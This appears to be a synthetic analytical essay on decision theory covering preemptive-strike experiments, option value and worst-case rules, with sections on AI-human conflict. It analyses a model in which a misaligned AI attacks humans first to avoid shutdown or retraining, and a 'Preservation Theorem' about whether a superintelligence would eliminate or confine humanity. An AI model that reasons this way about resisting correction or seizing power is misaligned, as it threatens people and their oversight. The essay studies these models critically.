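Messages are useless in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would strike even if it were sure the other would not. Baliga and Sjöström warn that a large first-strike advantage tends to produce that game. They also point out that talk cannot solve Schelling's original problem if a faulty warning system causes it, because a sincere promise does not prevent a false alarm.

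### Pre-emptive strikes in the laboratory

If people strike out of fear, they should stop when the other side can no longer strike them. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) tested this in *Preemptive strike* with a game in which two people can each press a button. In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic describes it as a one-shot game between people who know nothing about each other.

In the experiment reported in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), each player started with 1,500 yen and had 60 seconds to press a button. The first to press paid 100 yen and ended with 1,400. The other lost 1,000 yen, ended with 500 and could no longer press. If neither pressed, both kept their 1,500 yen.

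When both players could attack, almost half did. In a second condition, only one player in each pair had a working button, so holding was strictly dominant for that player in monetary terms. One of these 26 players attacked. With so few subjects, the true rate could be as high as about 20%, still well below the rate in the first condition. Spite would have been a motive in both conditions but fear only in the first, so fear explains most of the attacks.

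Whether attacking was irrational depends on how many people attack, and the attackers' fear was correct because enough other players were also afraid. Simunovic describes restraint as the choice that maximises a player's benefit, and says the players had no reasonable expectation that the other would want to attack. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, suggest treating a mutual attack as a race that each player has an even chance of winning. On that assumption, a mutual attack in the 2013 game is worth 950 yen to each player, and attacking earns more on average than holding back once the other player's chance of attacking passes 18%. If half the players attack, a player earns an average of 1,175 yen by attacking and 1,000 by holding back.

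The same calculation can be made for two later versions of the game.

| Experiment | Starting money, cost and damage (yen) | Attack rate above which attacking pays | Observed attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,500; 100; 1,000 | 18% | almost 50% |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 500; 100; 400 | 40% | about 40% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000; 100; 500 | 33% | 19.3% |

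In the third experiment most players held, and those who attacked could expect to earn about 42 yen less than those who held. The point at which attacking pays was lower here than in the second experiment, but the attack rate does not simply follow that point. The attack rate also varied in the original game. When Simunovic and colleagues divided players into two groups, 32% attacked a member of the other group and 29% attacked a member of their own.

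Mifune and colleagues also let teams of three play. They expected people facing a team to be more afraid and therefore to attack more often. Instead, single players attacked teams about as often as they attacked each other, while teams facing a single player attacked about twice as often. The researchers suggest that the teams may have wrongly expected a lone opponent to panic and attack. This would be an example of Schelling's fear of another's fear, but the experiment did not test that explanation, and the teams also had more money to lose.

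Kashihara and Shimizu (2024) changed the game so that an attack no longer protected the attacker. Each of their 1,153 Japanese participants had 500 points and could attack, defend or do nothing. An attack cost 100 points and took 400 from the other player. Defending also cost 100 and blocked any attack. Speed no longer mattered, and if both players attacked, both ended with nothing.

| | Other does nothing | Other attacks | Other defends |
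|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| Attack | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Defend | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Doing nothing is better than attacking whatever the other player does, although the other player can still attack. About 13% of participants attacked, whether they believed their opponent was Japanese or an immigrant. Between 42% and 48% paid to defend themselves, which is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 25%. Participants were still afraid, but most of those who acted on that fear chose protection that did not hurt anyone. The stakes were only a fifth of a yen per point, so the new rules may not be the only reason the results differed from those of the original experiment.

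### Humans and a misaligned AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans and advanced AI systems could face a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The AI in their model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals people do not want. It can plan strategically and is moderately powerful, so people cannot simply switch it off, but it might lose an all-out conflict. The AI in the LessWrong debate, by contrast, is so powerful that it would have nothing to fear from humans.

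Each side can attack or ignore the other. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

These payoffs are the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0 multiplied by a thousand, so attacking is dominant for both sides. Salib and Goldstein derive them from current law, which treats an AI system as its owner's property. A company has a strong incentive to replace a system that wastes expensive computing power on its own goals, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first. It would also gain the resources humans now use.

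They make four assumptions about an attack: a successful attacker gains resources, attacking is costly, striking is better than being struck, and mutual attacks destroy the most value. These don't include the crucial assumption, which is that victory is worth more than peace. All four would still be true if attacking a peaceful opponent yielded 2,500 instead of 5,000, because fighting might destroy more than the winner seized. The game would then be a stag hunt, in which ignoring the other side is best if *p* is at least two thirds.

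Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the game could be a stag hunt or Chicken. They choose the prisoner's dilemma because it applies widely and is the hardest of these problems to solve. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post about their model, accepts that the default is close to a prisoner's dilemma. The choice of game matters a great deal for policy. Reassuring the AI could prevent a conflict caused by fear, but would achieve nothing if the AI stood to gain by attacking even the most peaceful humans.

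The article first considers giving AIs basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make the AI work for them, but would have to treat it less harshly. Exploiting an obedient AI would then yield 3,500 for humans and 1,500 for the AI. The AI would obey, because rebelling against humans who exploit it yields only 1,000. Humans would keep exploiting it, since leaving it alone yields them only 3,000.

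This peace depends on the exact payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 to humans, they would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI. They would keep at most 2,999, which is less than they would get by leaving the AI alone. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would respect its protections for long, since every improvement in its treatment leaves humans worse off.

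Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to attack would be unenforceable, since a successful attacker could destroy the courts, but ordinary trades are small enough to enforce. An AI might, for example, develop a vaccine in return for computing power. In the model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking a peaceful partner.

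The article claims that "cooperation, rather than conflict, becomes the dominant strategy". Its final table contradicts this, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. The new game is a stag hunt, so whether a side should trade depends on *p*, the probability that the other side will not attack. If peaceful trade is worth *V* in total, trading is best only if *p* is at least 1,000 ÷ (*V* − 4,000). Each side must be 99.9% sure that the other will not attack when *V* is 5,001, but only about 17% sure when *V* is 10,000. More valuable trade lowers the required probability, but never to zero.

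Even this result holds only if the players are extremely patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives later payoffs less weight, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade counts for 1% less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 300. The series is worth more than 5,000 only if each trade counts for more than 99.94% as much as the one before.

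Humans must also still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans might, even if AIs become better at every task, because an AI could still gain by leaving some work to humans and spending its own time on what it does best. They concede that if human labour became worthless to AIs, seizing human resources would again be the AIs' dominant strategy.

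## Irreversibility and the value of keeping a choice open

A landowner who keeps a forest this year can still cut it down next year, but cannot undo cutting it down. A government deciding what to do with a disarmed rival is in the same position. Many arguments for preservation rest on this asymmetry. The decision is still one-off in that the chooser expects no reward or punishment from the other party, though she expects to face her own choice again when she knows more.

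### A choice in two periods

Suppose felling the forest pays 10, whether the landowner does it now or next year. By next year she will know whether the standing forest is worth 30 or nothing, and she thinks the probability of 30 is 0.3.

| | Worthless (0.7) | Valuable (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep for ever | 0 | 30 | 9 |
| Wait, then decide | 10 | 30 | 16 |

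If she had to choose now between felling the forest and keeping it forever, felling would have the higher expected value. But if she waits, she can find out whether the forest is valuable and fell it only if it is worthless. Waiting weakly dominates felling now, because it gives the same result if the forest is worthless and a better one if it is valuable.

Now suppose the timber deteriorates, so that felling next year pays only 8. Waiting then yields 8 if the forest is worthless and 30 if it is valuable. Its expected value is 14.6, still well above 10, but it is no longer dominant, because it is worse by 2 in the worthless state. The landowner now needs an estimate of the probabilities, since waiting is the better bet only if the chance of a valuable forest is above one in eleven. (If the 2 were instead a year's upkeep, which she would pay in both states, the expected value of waiting would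 be 14.0.)

Let *g* be the gain from eliminating something now, *w* the amount by which delay reduces that gain, and *v*(*s*) its value if kept in state *s*. Waiting yields the larger of *v*(*s*) and *g* − *w*. If *w* is zero, this is never less than *g*, so waiting cannot be worse than eliminating now. If *w* is positive, waiting is worse in any state where *v*(*s*) is below *g*.

The option to eliminate later can make preserving strictly dominant only if *w* is negative, for example because visitors pay to see the forest in the meantime. Otherwise, late elimination is never better than early elimination, so preserving is strictly better in every state only if *v*(*s*) is above *g* in every state, and then the landowner would never use the option.

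### Quasi-option value

Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s to correct a common practice in cost-benefit analysis. Analysts replaced an uncertain future benefit with its average (9 for the forest) and compared that with the gain from development. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that using averages leads people to make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar conclusion and introduced the term quasi-option value for the value that averages leave out.

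Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the formula. For someone who has preserved the forest so far,

quasi-option value = E[max(keep, eliminate)] − max(E[keep], E[eliminate]),

where E stands for the expected value. In the first term, the chooser learns the facts and then picks the better action. In the second, she picks the action that is better on average. When waiting is free, the forest's quasi-option value is 16 − 10 = 6. When late felling pays only 8, it is 14.6 − 9 = 5.6. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, analysed this quantity, which, as Fisher explains, is the value of information to someone who has not yet developed the land. News about a forest's worth is no use to someone who has already felled it.

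Preserving can be the worse choice even when quasi-option value is positive. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) correct the economist A. Myrick Freeman for confusing quasi-option value with the net benefit of preserving. Suppose late felling pays 8 and the chance that the forest is valuable is only 0.05. Waiting then has an expected value of 9.1 for a landowner who learns whether the forest is valuable, and 8 for one who learns nothing, so the quasi-option value is 1.1. Felling now is still better than waiting by 0.9. Fisher and Hanemann point out that Arrow and Fisher had already said that an irreversible action may be worth taking.

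Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use a related measure in their work on business investments. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that it can differ from quasi-option value, although Fisher had argued that the two were equivalent. Quasi-option value is the gain from learning, given that one waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the gain from being able to wait, given that one will learn. When late felling pays 8 and the forest has its original 0.3 chance of being valuable, quasi-option value is 5.6 and Dixit and Pindyck's measure is 4.6. When the chance is 0.05, they are 1.1 and zero. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the safer guide because waiting is better than felling now whenever the measure is positive.

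The value of waiting depends on how much the chooser might regret having acted. Burri (2019), in *The Option Value of Life*, explains this using the economist Ben Bernanke's bad news principle. For someone who has felled a forest, the bad news is learning that it was valuable. If a valuable forest were worth 50 instead of 30, free waiting would be worth 22 instead of 16. If a worthless forest turned out to be a burden of −5, waiting would still be worth 16, because the landowner would fell it anyway.

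### Why free information cannot hurt a lone chooser

The statistician I. J. Good published a general proof in 1967 that free evidence is worth collecting. He assumes that the chooser maximises expected utility and revises her probabilities in the standard way. Whatever she learns, she can still take the action that looked best beforehand, and she switches only if she now expects another action to be better. Averaged over everything she might learn, her expected result therefore cannot be worse than if she had decided at once. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's proof to evidence that the chooser is not certain of.

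*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) explains how the mathematician David Blackwell compared sources of information. He counted one source as more informative than another if every user would expect to do at least as well with it, whatever her options and payoffs.

These results concern expected value and do not make waiting dominant. Suppose waiting is free but gives the landowner only a survey that is right 90% of the time.

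| Forest | Survey result | Probability | Fell now | Wait and follow the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable | Valuable | 0.27 | 10 | 30 |
| Valuable | Worthless | 0.03 | 10 | 10 |
| Worthless | Worthless | 0.63 | 10 | 10 |
| Worthless | Valuable | 0.07 | 10 | 0 |

Waiting has an expected value of 14.7, but in the last row it is worse than felling now, because the survey leads her to keep a worthless forest. She could avoid this by felling the forest next year whatever the result, but then she would gain nothing by waiting. Preserving the forest gives her more options, but choosing between them on imperfect evidence can leave her worse off than if she had felled it now.

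The case for waiting also relies on four assumptions:

- Waiting is free.
- The chooser will still be able to eliminate later.
- Whoever makes the later choice will use the information well.
- Nobody reacts to the delay.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" when it is stated without the presuppositions of the proof.

### Costly delay and lost opportunities

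The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that delaying an action often reduces its total benefit and sometimes means missing the opportunity altogether. It also describes reversibility as a matter of degree, so a landowner who could partly replant her forest would lose less by felling it than one who could not.

Sometimes the chooser cannot learn what she needs to know by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast. Drilling exploratory wells may be the only way to find out whether there is enough oil to be worth extracting, which strengthens the case for some development. They think this is unusual, because the main uncertainty is more often about what would be lost to development. Biologists, for example, can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without felling the forest.

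The opportunity to eliminate may also disappear. Suppose again that felling next year would yield 10, but that a new law will forbid it with probability *r*, in which case a worthless forest would yield nothing. The expected value of waiting falls to 16 − 7*r*, so waiting is better than felling now unless the law is more than 86% likely. The danger is greater if the preserved party is a rival that may rearm. Let *r* now be the probability that the rival becomes too strong to eliminate, and suppose that an unwanted rival of that strength would inflict a loss of 20. Waiting would then be worth 16 − 21*r*, and a 29% chance would make it worse than eliminating the rival now. In both cases, waiting does not dominate immediate elimination if *r* is positive.

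### When expected learning does not favour caution

Epstein proves in two cases that the prospect of learning more makes people more cautious about irreversible choices. The first is an all-or-nothing choice. If a landowner would keep her forest while expecting a rough survey, she would also keep it while expecting a better one, because the better survey cannot lower the expected value of waiting and does not affect the value of felling now. In the second case, a planner can pave over any share of a piece of farmland, and today's paving affects later benefits only by limiting how much farmland can remain.

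Saving is different. Epstein considers someone who divides her wealth between three periods, with an uncertain return on what she saves in the second. If she will learn the return before making her second decision, she may spend either less or more in the first period, even though spending is irreversible. She has a reason to save more because she will be able to use her savings better. But the information also improves her prospects for any given amount saved, so she can afford to spend more now. The net effect depends on her relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to her as she gets richer. She saves more if it is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

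Suppose a saver's coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2, her first-period savings earn no interest, and each unit she saves in the second period will return either 1 or one ninth, with equal probability. If she weights all three periods equally, expecting to learn the return before she chooses her second-period saving lowers her first-period saving from 76.4% of her wealth to 76.0%. The effect is small here, but it makes her less cautious.

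Economists disagree about how often learning fails to favour caution. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the exceptions are special cases and probably unimportant in practice. They show that conditions other economists had thought necessary for learning to favour caution are only sufficient, so learning may favour caution even when those conditions aren't met. *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* agrees that the effect is more widespread than economists had recognised, but finds that it fails when people are very reluctant to move consumption from one period to another. In Epstein's saving model, this is the same as being highly risk-averse.

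These exceptions matter when deciding how much to preserve, but they do not arise when the only choice is whether to eliminate one indivisible party. Even then, expecting to learn more strengthens the case for waiting but does not settle it, because the disadvantages of delay may still outweigh the benefits.

### Later choosers with bad aims

The person who keeps a choice open may not be the one who later makes it. This is the main objection in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a forum post about human extinction. Some people argue that we should keep civilisation going even if we are unsure whether humanity's future will be good, because our descendants will know more and could always choose to end it. The post replies that the people in the worst futures are the least likely to be able or motivated to end it. If they could reflect carefully and act together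 for everyone's good, their world would probably not have become so bad. The post recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives, and does not recommend increasing the risk of extinction.

A change to the two-period example shows why the timing of bad decisions matters. Suppose the preserved thing will prove to be worth either 30, with probability 0.3, or −60, with probability 0.7, and eliminating it is worth 10 now or later. If the later chooser is reliable, waiting is still worth 16. Now suppose that one time in ten the later chooser is unable or unwilling to eliminate anything. If this is equally likely in both states, waiting is worth 11.1, which is still better than eliminating now. If it happens equally often overall but only in the bad state, when elimination is needed, waiting is worth 9, which is worse than eliminating now.

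Option value may still matter despite the objection. Lukas Gloor, a researcher quoted in the post, accepts that it makes preventing extinction considerably more important, though he thinks people often exaggerate its weight. Good futures may also contain mistakes that better-informed descendants could correct. One commenter says the argument works best for a person keeping her own options open, but adds that such a person might still become selfish or lose her ideals.

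### When the other side reacts

Unlike a forest whose owner is waiting for a survey, a rival may react to the delay. Suppose a government can eliminate a rival now or later for a payoff of 10. The rival has a 0.4 probability of turning out to be worth 30 to the government as a trading partner and will otherwise be worth nothing. Neither side yet knows which. The rival gets 4 if it survives unharmed and 0 if eliminated. It can also strike first, which gives it 2 and leaves the government with 5.

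If the government will never learn what the rival is worth, it expects 12 from keeping the rival and 10 from eliminating it, so the rival is safe and has no reason to strike. If the government will learn what the rival is worth, it will eliminate the rival 60% of the time. A rival that knows this expects only 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 from holding, so it strikes.

| What the government will learn | Rival's best reply | Government's expected payoff from preserving |
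|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hold | 12 |
| The truth, without the rival knowing | Hold | 18 |
| The truth, with the rival knowing | Strike | 5 |

A government that foresees the strike will eliminate the rival immediately and get 10, leaving the rival with nothing. If the government could never have learned the truth, it would have got 12 and the rival would have got 4. Preserving the rival would be worth 12 again if the government gave up the power to eliminate it later and the rival could be sure of this.

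This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that collecting evidence does not change the state of the world. Here, collecting evidence changes what the rival does. Delay may also change the rival's behaviour by revealing something about the government's intentions.

### Weak dominance as an axiom

*An Informational Preservation Framework for Decision Making under Radical Uncertainty*, a self-published essay from 2026, defines information as a system's capacity to generate distinct future trajectories. Its only axiom is that when we are radically uncertain about the value of possible futures, "preserving possibilities weakly dominates eliminating them". A longer version, posted as *Foundations, Operationalization, and Implications for Artificial Intelligence Governance*, calls preservation "the dominant strategy under uncertainty".

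According to the essay, nobody can prove the axiom, just as nobody can prove any basic value. But weak dominance depends on payoffs, so anyone who accepts a particular set of payoffs can check whether it holds. For the landowner who will learn the truth next year, weak dominance holds if late felling pays 10 but fails if late felling pays 8. Anyone who adopts it as an axiom assumes in advance that no case is like the second one. They also assume that anything harmful can be eliminated before it does damage, but some of the many possible futures of a stock of smallpox virus include an outbreak.

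Radical uncertainty makes these assumptions harder to defend, because the less we know, the more states we have to check. If we cannot rule out that a preserved thing will do irreparable harm, we cannot claim that preserving it is weakly dominant. The longer version concludes that preserving is "more robust than destroying", which is closer to a rule about avoiding bad outcomes than to dominance.

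One of the four practical reasons the longer version gives for the axiom is that nobody can fully calculate the future value of anything. This may be true, but waiting has quasi-option value only if the chooser can learn something relevant in the meantime. The OECD treats the opportunity to learn as a separate requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Partial learning would give waiting some value, but the survey example shows that it would not make waiting dominant.

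Another reason to preserve things that seem useless is that some have later proved valuable. Number theory once seemed useless and later became essential to cryptography, and satellite navigation relies on general relativity. Such cases are evidence that apparently useless things are more likely to prove valuable than people assume. They support a higher expected value for preserving such things, but they cannot show that preserving them is never worse than discarding them.

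The essay also appeals to thermodynamics, since destroying information increases entropy irreversibly. But preserving things uses energy and materials, and some of that use is irreversible too. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs in one direction. An argument from irreversibility therefore needs to explain which losses matter most.

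The remaining reason is the asymmetry that began this line of argument, which is that we can still discard something later if we keep it now, but can't recover it once we destroy it. The essay compares this to risk aversion, but Fisher explains that quasi-option value does not depend on risk aversion. The landowner gains from waiting when it is free, even if she cares only about average outcomes. Arrow and Fisher's model would have been a better comparison and would have made the necessary conditions explicit.

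In practice the essay allows for preservation, elimination, or control without destruction, depending on how each would affect the total range of future possibilities. This is sensible, because preserving an invasive species may cause several others to die out. But someone who weighs one loss of possibilities against another is no longer relying on dominance.

The essay's final recommendation is to delegate global coordination to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities at or above human level. AI systems would then make many of the later choices. According to the longer version, nobody has yet worked out how to make such systems pursue the aims people intend, and the framework works only if somebody does.

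## Worst-case reasoning is not dominance

Expected-value arguments require probabilities. Someone deciding whether to spare a rival or a rare species may know the possible results and how good or bad each would be, but have no probabilities she trusts. Decision theorists call this choice under ignorance. A natural response is to compare the worst result of each action. This comparison can support preserving, but it does not make preserving dominant.

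### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin is the rule of choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, the mathematician Abraham Wald adapted it from von Neumann's work on games by treating uncertainty as an opponent who wants to harm the chooser. When a table lists losses instead of payoffs, the same rule means minimising the maximum loss and is usually called minimax.

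The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a different rule, minimax regret. The regret of an action in a given state is the best payoff available in that state minus the action's payoff. The chooser picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. *A Note on Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes her aim as being "least sorry concerning the outcome" when she looks back.

Suppose another party will prove either vital to the chooser or dangerous to her.

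| | Vital | Dangerous | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | −1 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
| Eliminate | −100 | 0 | −100 | 99 |

Both rules favour preserving. Its worst result is −50, compared with −100 for eliminating, and its largest regret is 50, compared with 99. But preserving is not dominant, because eliminating is better by 50 when the other party is dangerous.

If the chooser's loss from a dangerous survivor were 200 instead of 50, preserving would have a worst result of −200 and a largest regret of 200, and both rules would favour eliminating. Dominance fails whether that loss is 200, 50 or 0.01. Unlike dominance, maximin compares a loss in one column with a loss in the other, so the size of each loss matters.

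Strict dominance does guarantee that both rules favour preserving over eliminating when these are the only options. If preserving were better in every column, its worst result would be better than eliminating's result in that column, and so better than eliminating's worst result. Preserving would also have zero regret in every column.

Under minimax regret, adding a third option can change which of the first two the chooser takes. Suppose she could also seize the territory of the other party's allies, for a payoff of −150 if the party is vital and 60 if it is dangerous. With the original −50 restored, the largest regrets are 110 for preserving, 99 for eliminating and 149 for seizing. The chooser now eliminates, even though she rejects the new option. Adding an option cannot change whether one action dominates another, because dominance depends only on the payoffs of those two actions.

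### Why not simply assume equal probabilities?

A chooser who knows nothing about the probabilities could treat every state as equally likely, but the probabilities would then depend on how the states are divided. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, illustrate this with a dam that will cool a river and may stop a species of fish from spawning. The fish could survive because the water stays warm enough, or because the dam creates a new habitat downstream. If the states are extinction and survival, the probability of extinction is one half. If the two ways of surviving count as separate states, it is one third.

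Maximin avoids this problem, since splitting a state in two does not change the worst result. It also has some theoretical support. In a 1972 paper cited by Bishop and Scott, Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proposed four axioms for rational choice when there is no reason to think any state likelier than another. They found that a chooser who obeys the axioms considers only the best and worst results of each action.

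Maximin satisfies these axioms, but so does maximax, the rule of choosing the action whose best possible result is highest. In the table above, maximax favours eliminating, because the best result of eliminating is 0 and the best result of preserving is −1. The axioms therefore allow a cautious rule but don't require one.

### The safe minimum standard

Economists have argued for decades about worst-case rules for endangered species. The conservation economist Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a safe minimum standard, under which enough of a species and its habitat is kept to make extinction very unlikely. He called it "the conceptual relative of the min-max solution" in a game between man and nature. He also compared it to an insurance policy, which people buy to limit a serious loss, not to make a profit.

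In *The Economics of Endangered Species*, Bishop (1977) applied the standard to the California condor. About 50 of these vultures remained, and their last major nesting area was promising for oil and gas. He estimated that protecting them meant giving up about $3 million a year in development, and probably less. That was roughly 1% of what Americans spent on chewing gum. Nobody could say what the birds might be worth to future science. Protecting them was not dominant, because giving up the money would bring no scientific benefit if they never proved useful, but the worst case for losing them looked much worse than giving up $3 million a year.

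Bishop nevertheless thought that a strict minimax rule was too cautious. If losing the condor could cost at most $300 million, the rule would require society to spend $299,999,999 to save it, however unlikely the loss was. People do not follow such a rule when they drive cars, start businesses or leave some risks uninsured. Bishop and Scott add that nature may harm us but is not trying to, so there is little reason to plan as if it were.

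In *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (1978), Bishop recommended avoiding extinction unless the social costs are "unacceptably large". He saw the limit as a question of fairness between generations. Adding this limit makes the standard more sensible, but it also means the standard is no longer a pure worst-case rule. Someone has to decide how much the present generation should give up to spare later ones an uncertain loss, and they cannot do so from a table of maximum losses alone.

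### Insurance and lottery games

Even without a cost limit, the choice under the minimax rule depends on how one models the uncertainty. Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, compared two equally plausible games against nature. The rule favours preserving the species in one game and extinction in the other. They concluded that the standard is intuitively appealing but cannot be justified by game theory.

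Worst-case reasoning can lead to opposite choices in what are usually called the insurance game and the lottery game. Suppose preserving a wild plant costs 10, and a certain crop disease would cause a loss of 100 that a gene from the plant could prevent. In the insurance game, the chooser knows that the plant has the gene but not whether the disease will arrive.

| Insurance game | No disease | Disease |
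|---|---|---|
| Preserve | −10 | −10 |
| Let die out | 0 | −100 |

The worst result of preserving is −10, so maximin favours preserving. In the lottery game, the disease has already arrived, but the chooser does not know whether the plant has the gene.

| Lottery game | Plant has gene | Plant lacks gene |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | −10 | −110 |
| Let die out | −100 | −100 |

The worst result of preserving the plant is now −110, because the chooser might pay for it and still suffer the disease. The worst result of extinction is −100, so maximin favours extinction, even though paying 10 might prevent a loss of 100. If the chooser knows neither whether the disease will arrive nor whether the plant has the gene, the worst results are the same, so maximin still favours extinction.

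In both games, preserving is better by 90 in one column and worse by 10 in the other. Subtracting 100 from both entries in the "no disease" column gives the "plant lacks gene" column. This change affects both actions equally, so it arguably should not affect the choice between them. The mathematician John Milnor made this an axiom, called bonus invariance, and maximin violates it. Dominance satisfies it, and preserving is not dominant in either game.

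Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations of the safe minimum standard*, defends the standard by replacing minimax with minimax regret. Palmini treats the two games as parts of a larger one, in which they represent different kinds of uncertainty, and finds that minimax regret favours preservation in both. It also favours preservation in the example, where the largest regret is 10 for preserving and 90 for letting the plant die out, whichever game the chooser is playing.

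Palmini argues that this shifts the burden of argument from preservationists to developers. But preservation still depends on how much society gives up for it. In the example, letting the plant die out has the smaller maximum regret once preserving it costs more than 50.

In these games, nature is the only opponent. *Formalizing the Precautionary Principle Accounting for Strategic Interaction* (Hausken, 2018) extends them to settings where several players may act. Uncertainty about the payoffs can then turn one game into another, such as a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. A player unsure of the payoffs may therefore not know which game she is in.

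### Which states belong in the table?

Worst-case rules depend heavily on which states are listed as possible. Bishop and Scott cite work by David Simpson and Amy Craft, who estimated that one additional species was worth about $33,000 to pharmaceutical research. Losing a quarter of all species would cost about $111 billion, or 0.01% of projected gross world product. Bishop and Scott object that the estimate leaves out farming, energy and the natural systems that support life. It also relies on the assumption that one drug can readily replace another. So a much larger loss remains possible, and under minimax it would determine the decision.

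But anyone with enough imagination can think of a worse case. The economist Charles Perrings suggested using the worst loss that decision-makers find believable. Bishop and Scott doubt that this is enough, because ideas of what is believable may change after an irreversible decision. They use the word "nescience" for when the chooser cannot list all the possible states. They think maximin probably doesn't fully apply there, because it assumes a complete list, but they still recommend caution as a rule of thumb.

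Nescience is even more troublesome for a claim of dominance, because a single overlooked state could refute it.

### The Preservation Theorem

In *The Preservation Theorem*, a self-published web page, Rafa (2026) uses worst-case reasoning to argue that a superintelligence should not eliminate humanity. Rafa describes the theorem as a formal proof that elimination is strictly dominated for any ruin-averse superintelligence with finite computing power. Rafa developed the argument over six rounds of criticism from Gemini, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT.

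The argument uses the term "Knightian uncertainty" for uncertainty to which nobody can assign probabilities. It defines ruin as a permanent state in which a quantity Ψ stops growing. The growth of Ψ depends on a factor γ. Three axioms and five lemmas lead to the conclusion.

| Step | Claim |
|---|---|
| A0 | The superintelligence rejects any action that might bring ruin if a trivially costly alternative exists. |
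| A1 | The growth of Ψ depends on γ, and γ depends partly on having diverse minds outside the superintelligence. |
| A2 | Eliminating humanity destroys what humans would have gone on to create, and whether a simulation could replace this is undecidable. |
| L1 | The complexity of humanity's future is incomputable. |
| L2 | Uncertainty about γ after elimination is therefore Knightian. |
| L3 | The superintelligence cannot exclude a state, θ₁, in which γ is lower without humans than with them. |
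| L4 | In θ₁, eliminating humanity can cause ruin. |
| L5 | Preserving humanity costs almost nothing, since the biosphere needs about a billionth of the energy available to a civilisation that uses its star's whole output. |

Rafa concludes that elimination is strictly dominated because its maximum loss is ruin, while the maximum loss from preserving is close to zero. This conclusion doesn't follow from the maximum losses. Suppose the upkeep of humanity is 0.001. The table shows losses, so smaller numbers are better.

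| | Humans are indispensable (θ₁) | Humans are replaceable |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Eliminate | Ruin | 0 |

Preserving humans has a far smaller maximum loss, but if humans are replaceable, eliminating them is better by 0.001. Elimination is therefore not strictly dominated, or even weakly dominated. The page explains strict dominance as "there always exists a better alternative (preservation at trivial cost)". In game theory, strict dominance requires the alternative to be better in every state, and comparing maximum losses does not show this.

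The same mistake is possible with payoffs. Suppose an AI that shares the future with free humans is sure to get at least 0.1, while one that rules alone might get nothing. Maximin favours sharing, but sharing is not dominant if ruling alone yields 1 in a safe universe and sharing yields 0.5 there.

### Could preserving humanity bring ruin?

The table above also assumes that humans cannot cause ruin. L5 is an estimate of the energy they would use, not the damage they might do. For example, they might build a rival superintelligence that destroys the first. If this is possible, the maximum loss from preserving is also ruin, so the minimax rule gives a tie and A0 no longer rules out elimination.

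Rafa's own assumptions make such a state difficult to rule out. If humanity's future is so complex that we can't rule out that humans are indispensable, that complexity should also make it hard to rule out that they are lethal. Minimax regret even slightly favours elimination. If ruin counts as a loss of 1,000,000, the largest regret is 1,000,000 for preserving humans and 999,999.999 for eliminating them.

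A defender could reply that the superintelligence does not need to predict what humans will do if it can limit what they can do. A jailer does not need to know a prisoner's plans to know that the prisoner cannot open the lock. This reply is reasonable, but a superintelligence might similarly put a limit on how valuable human ideas could be without predicting each one. Strict confinement might also destroy the independent thinking that is supposed to make humans valuable.

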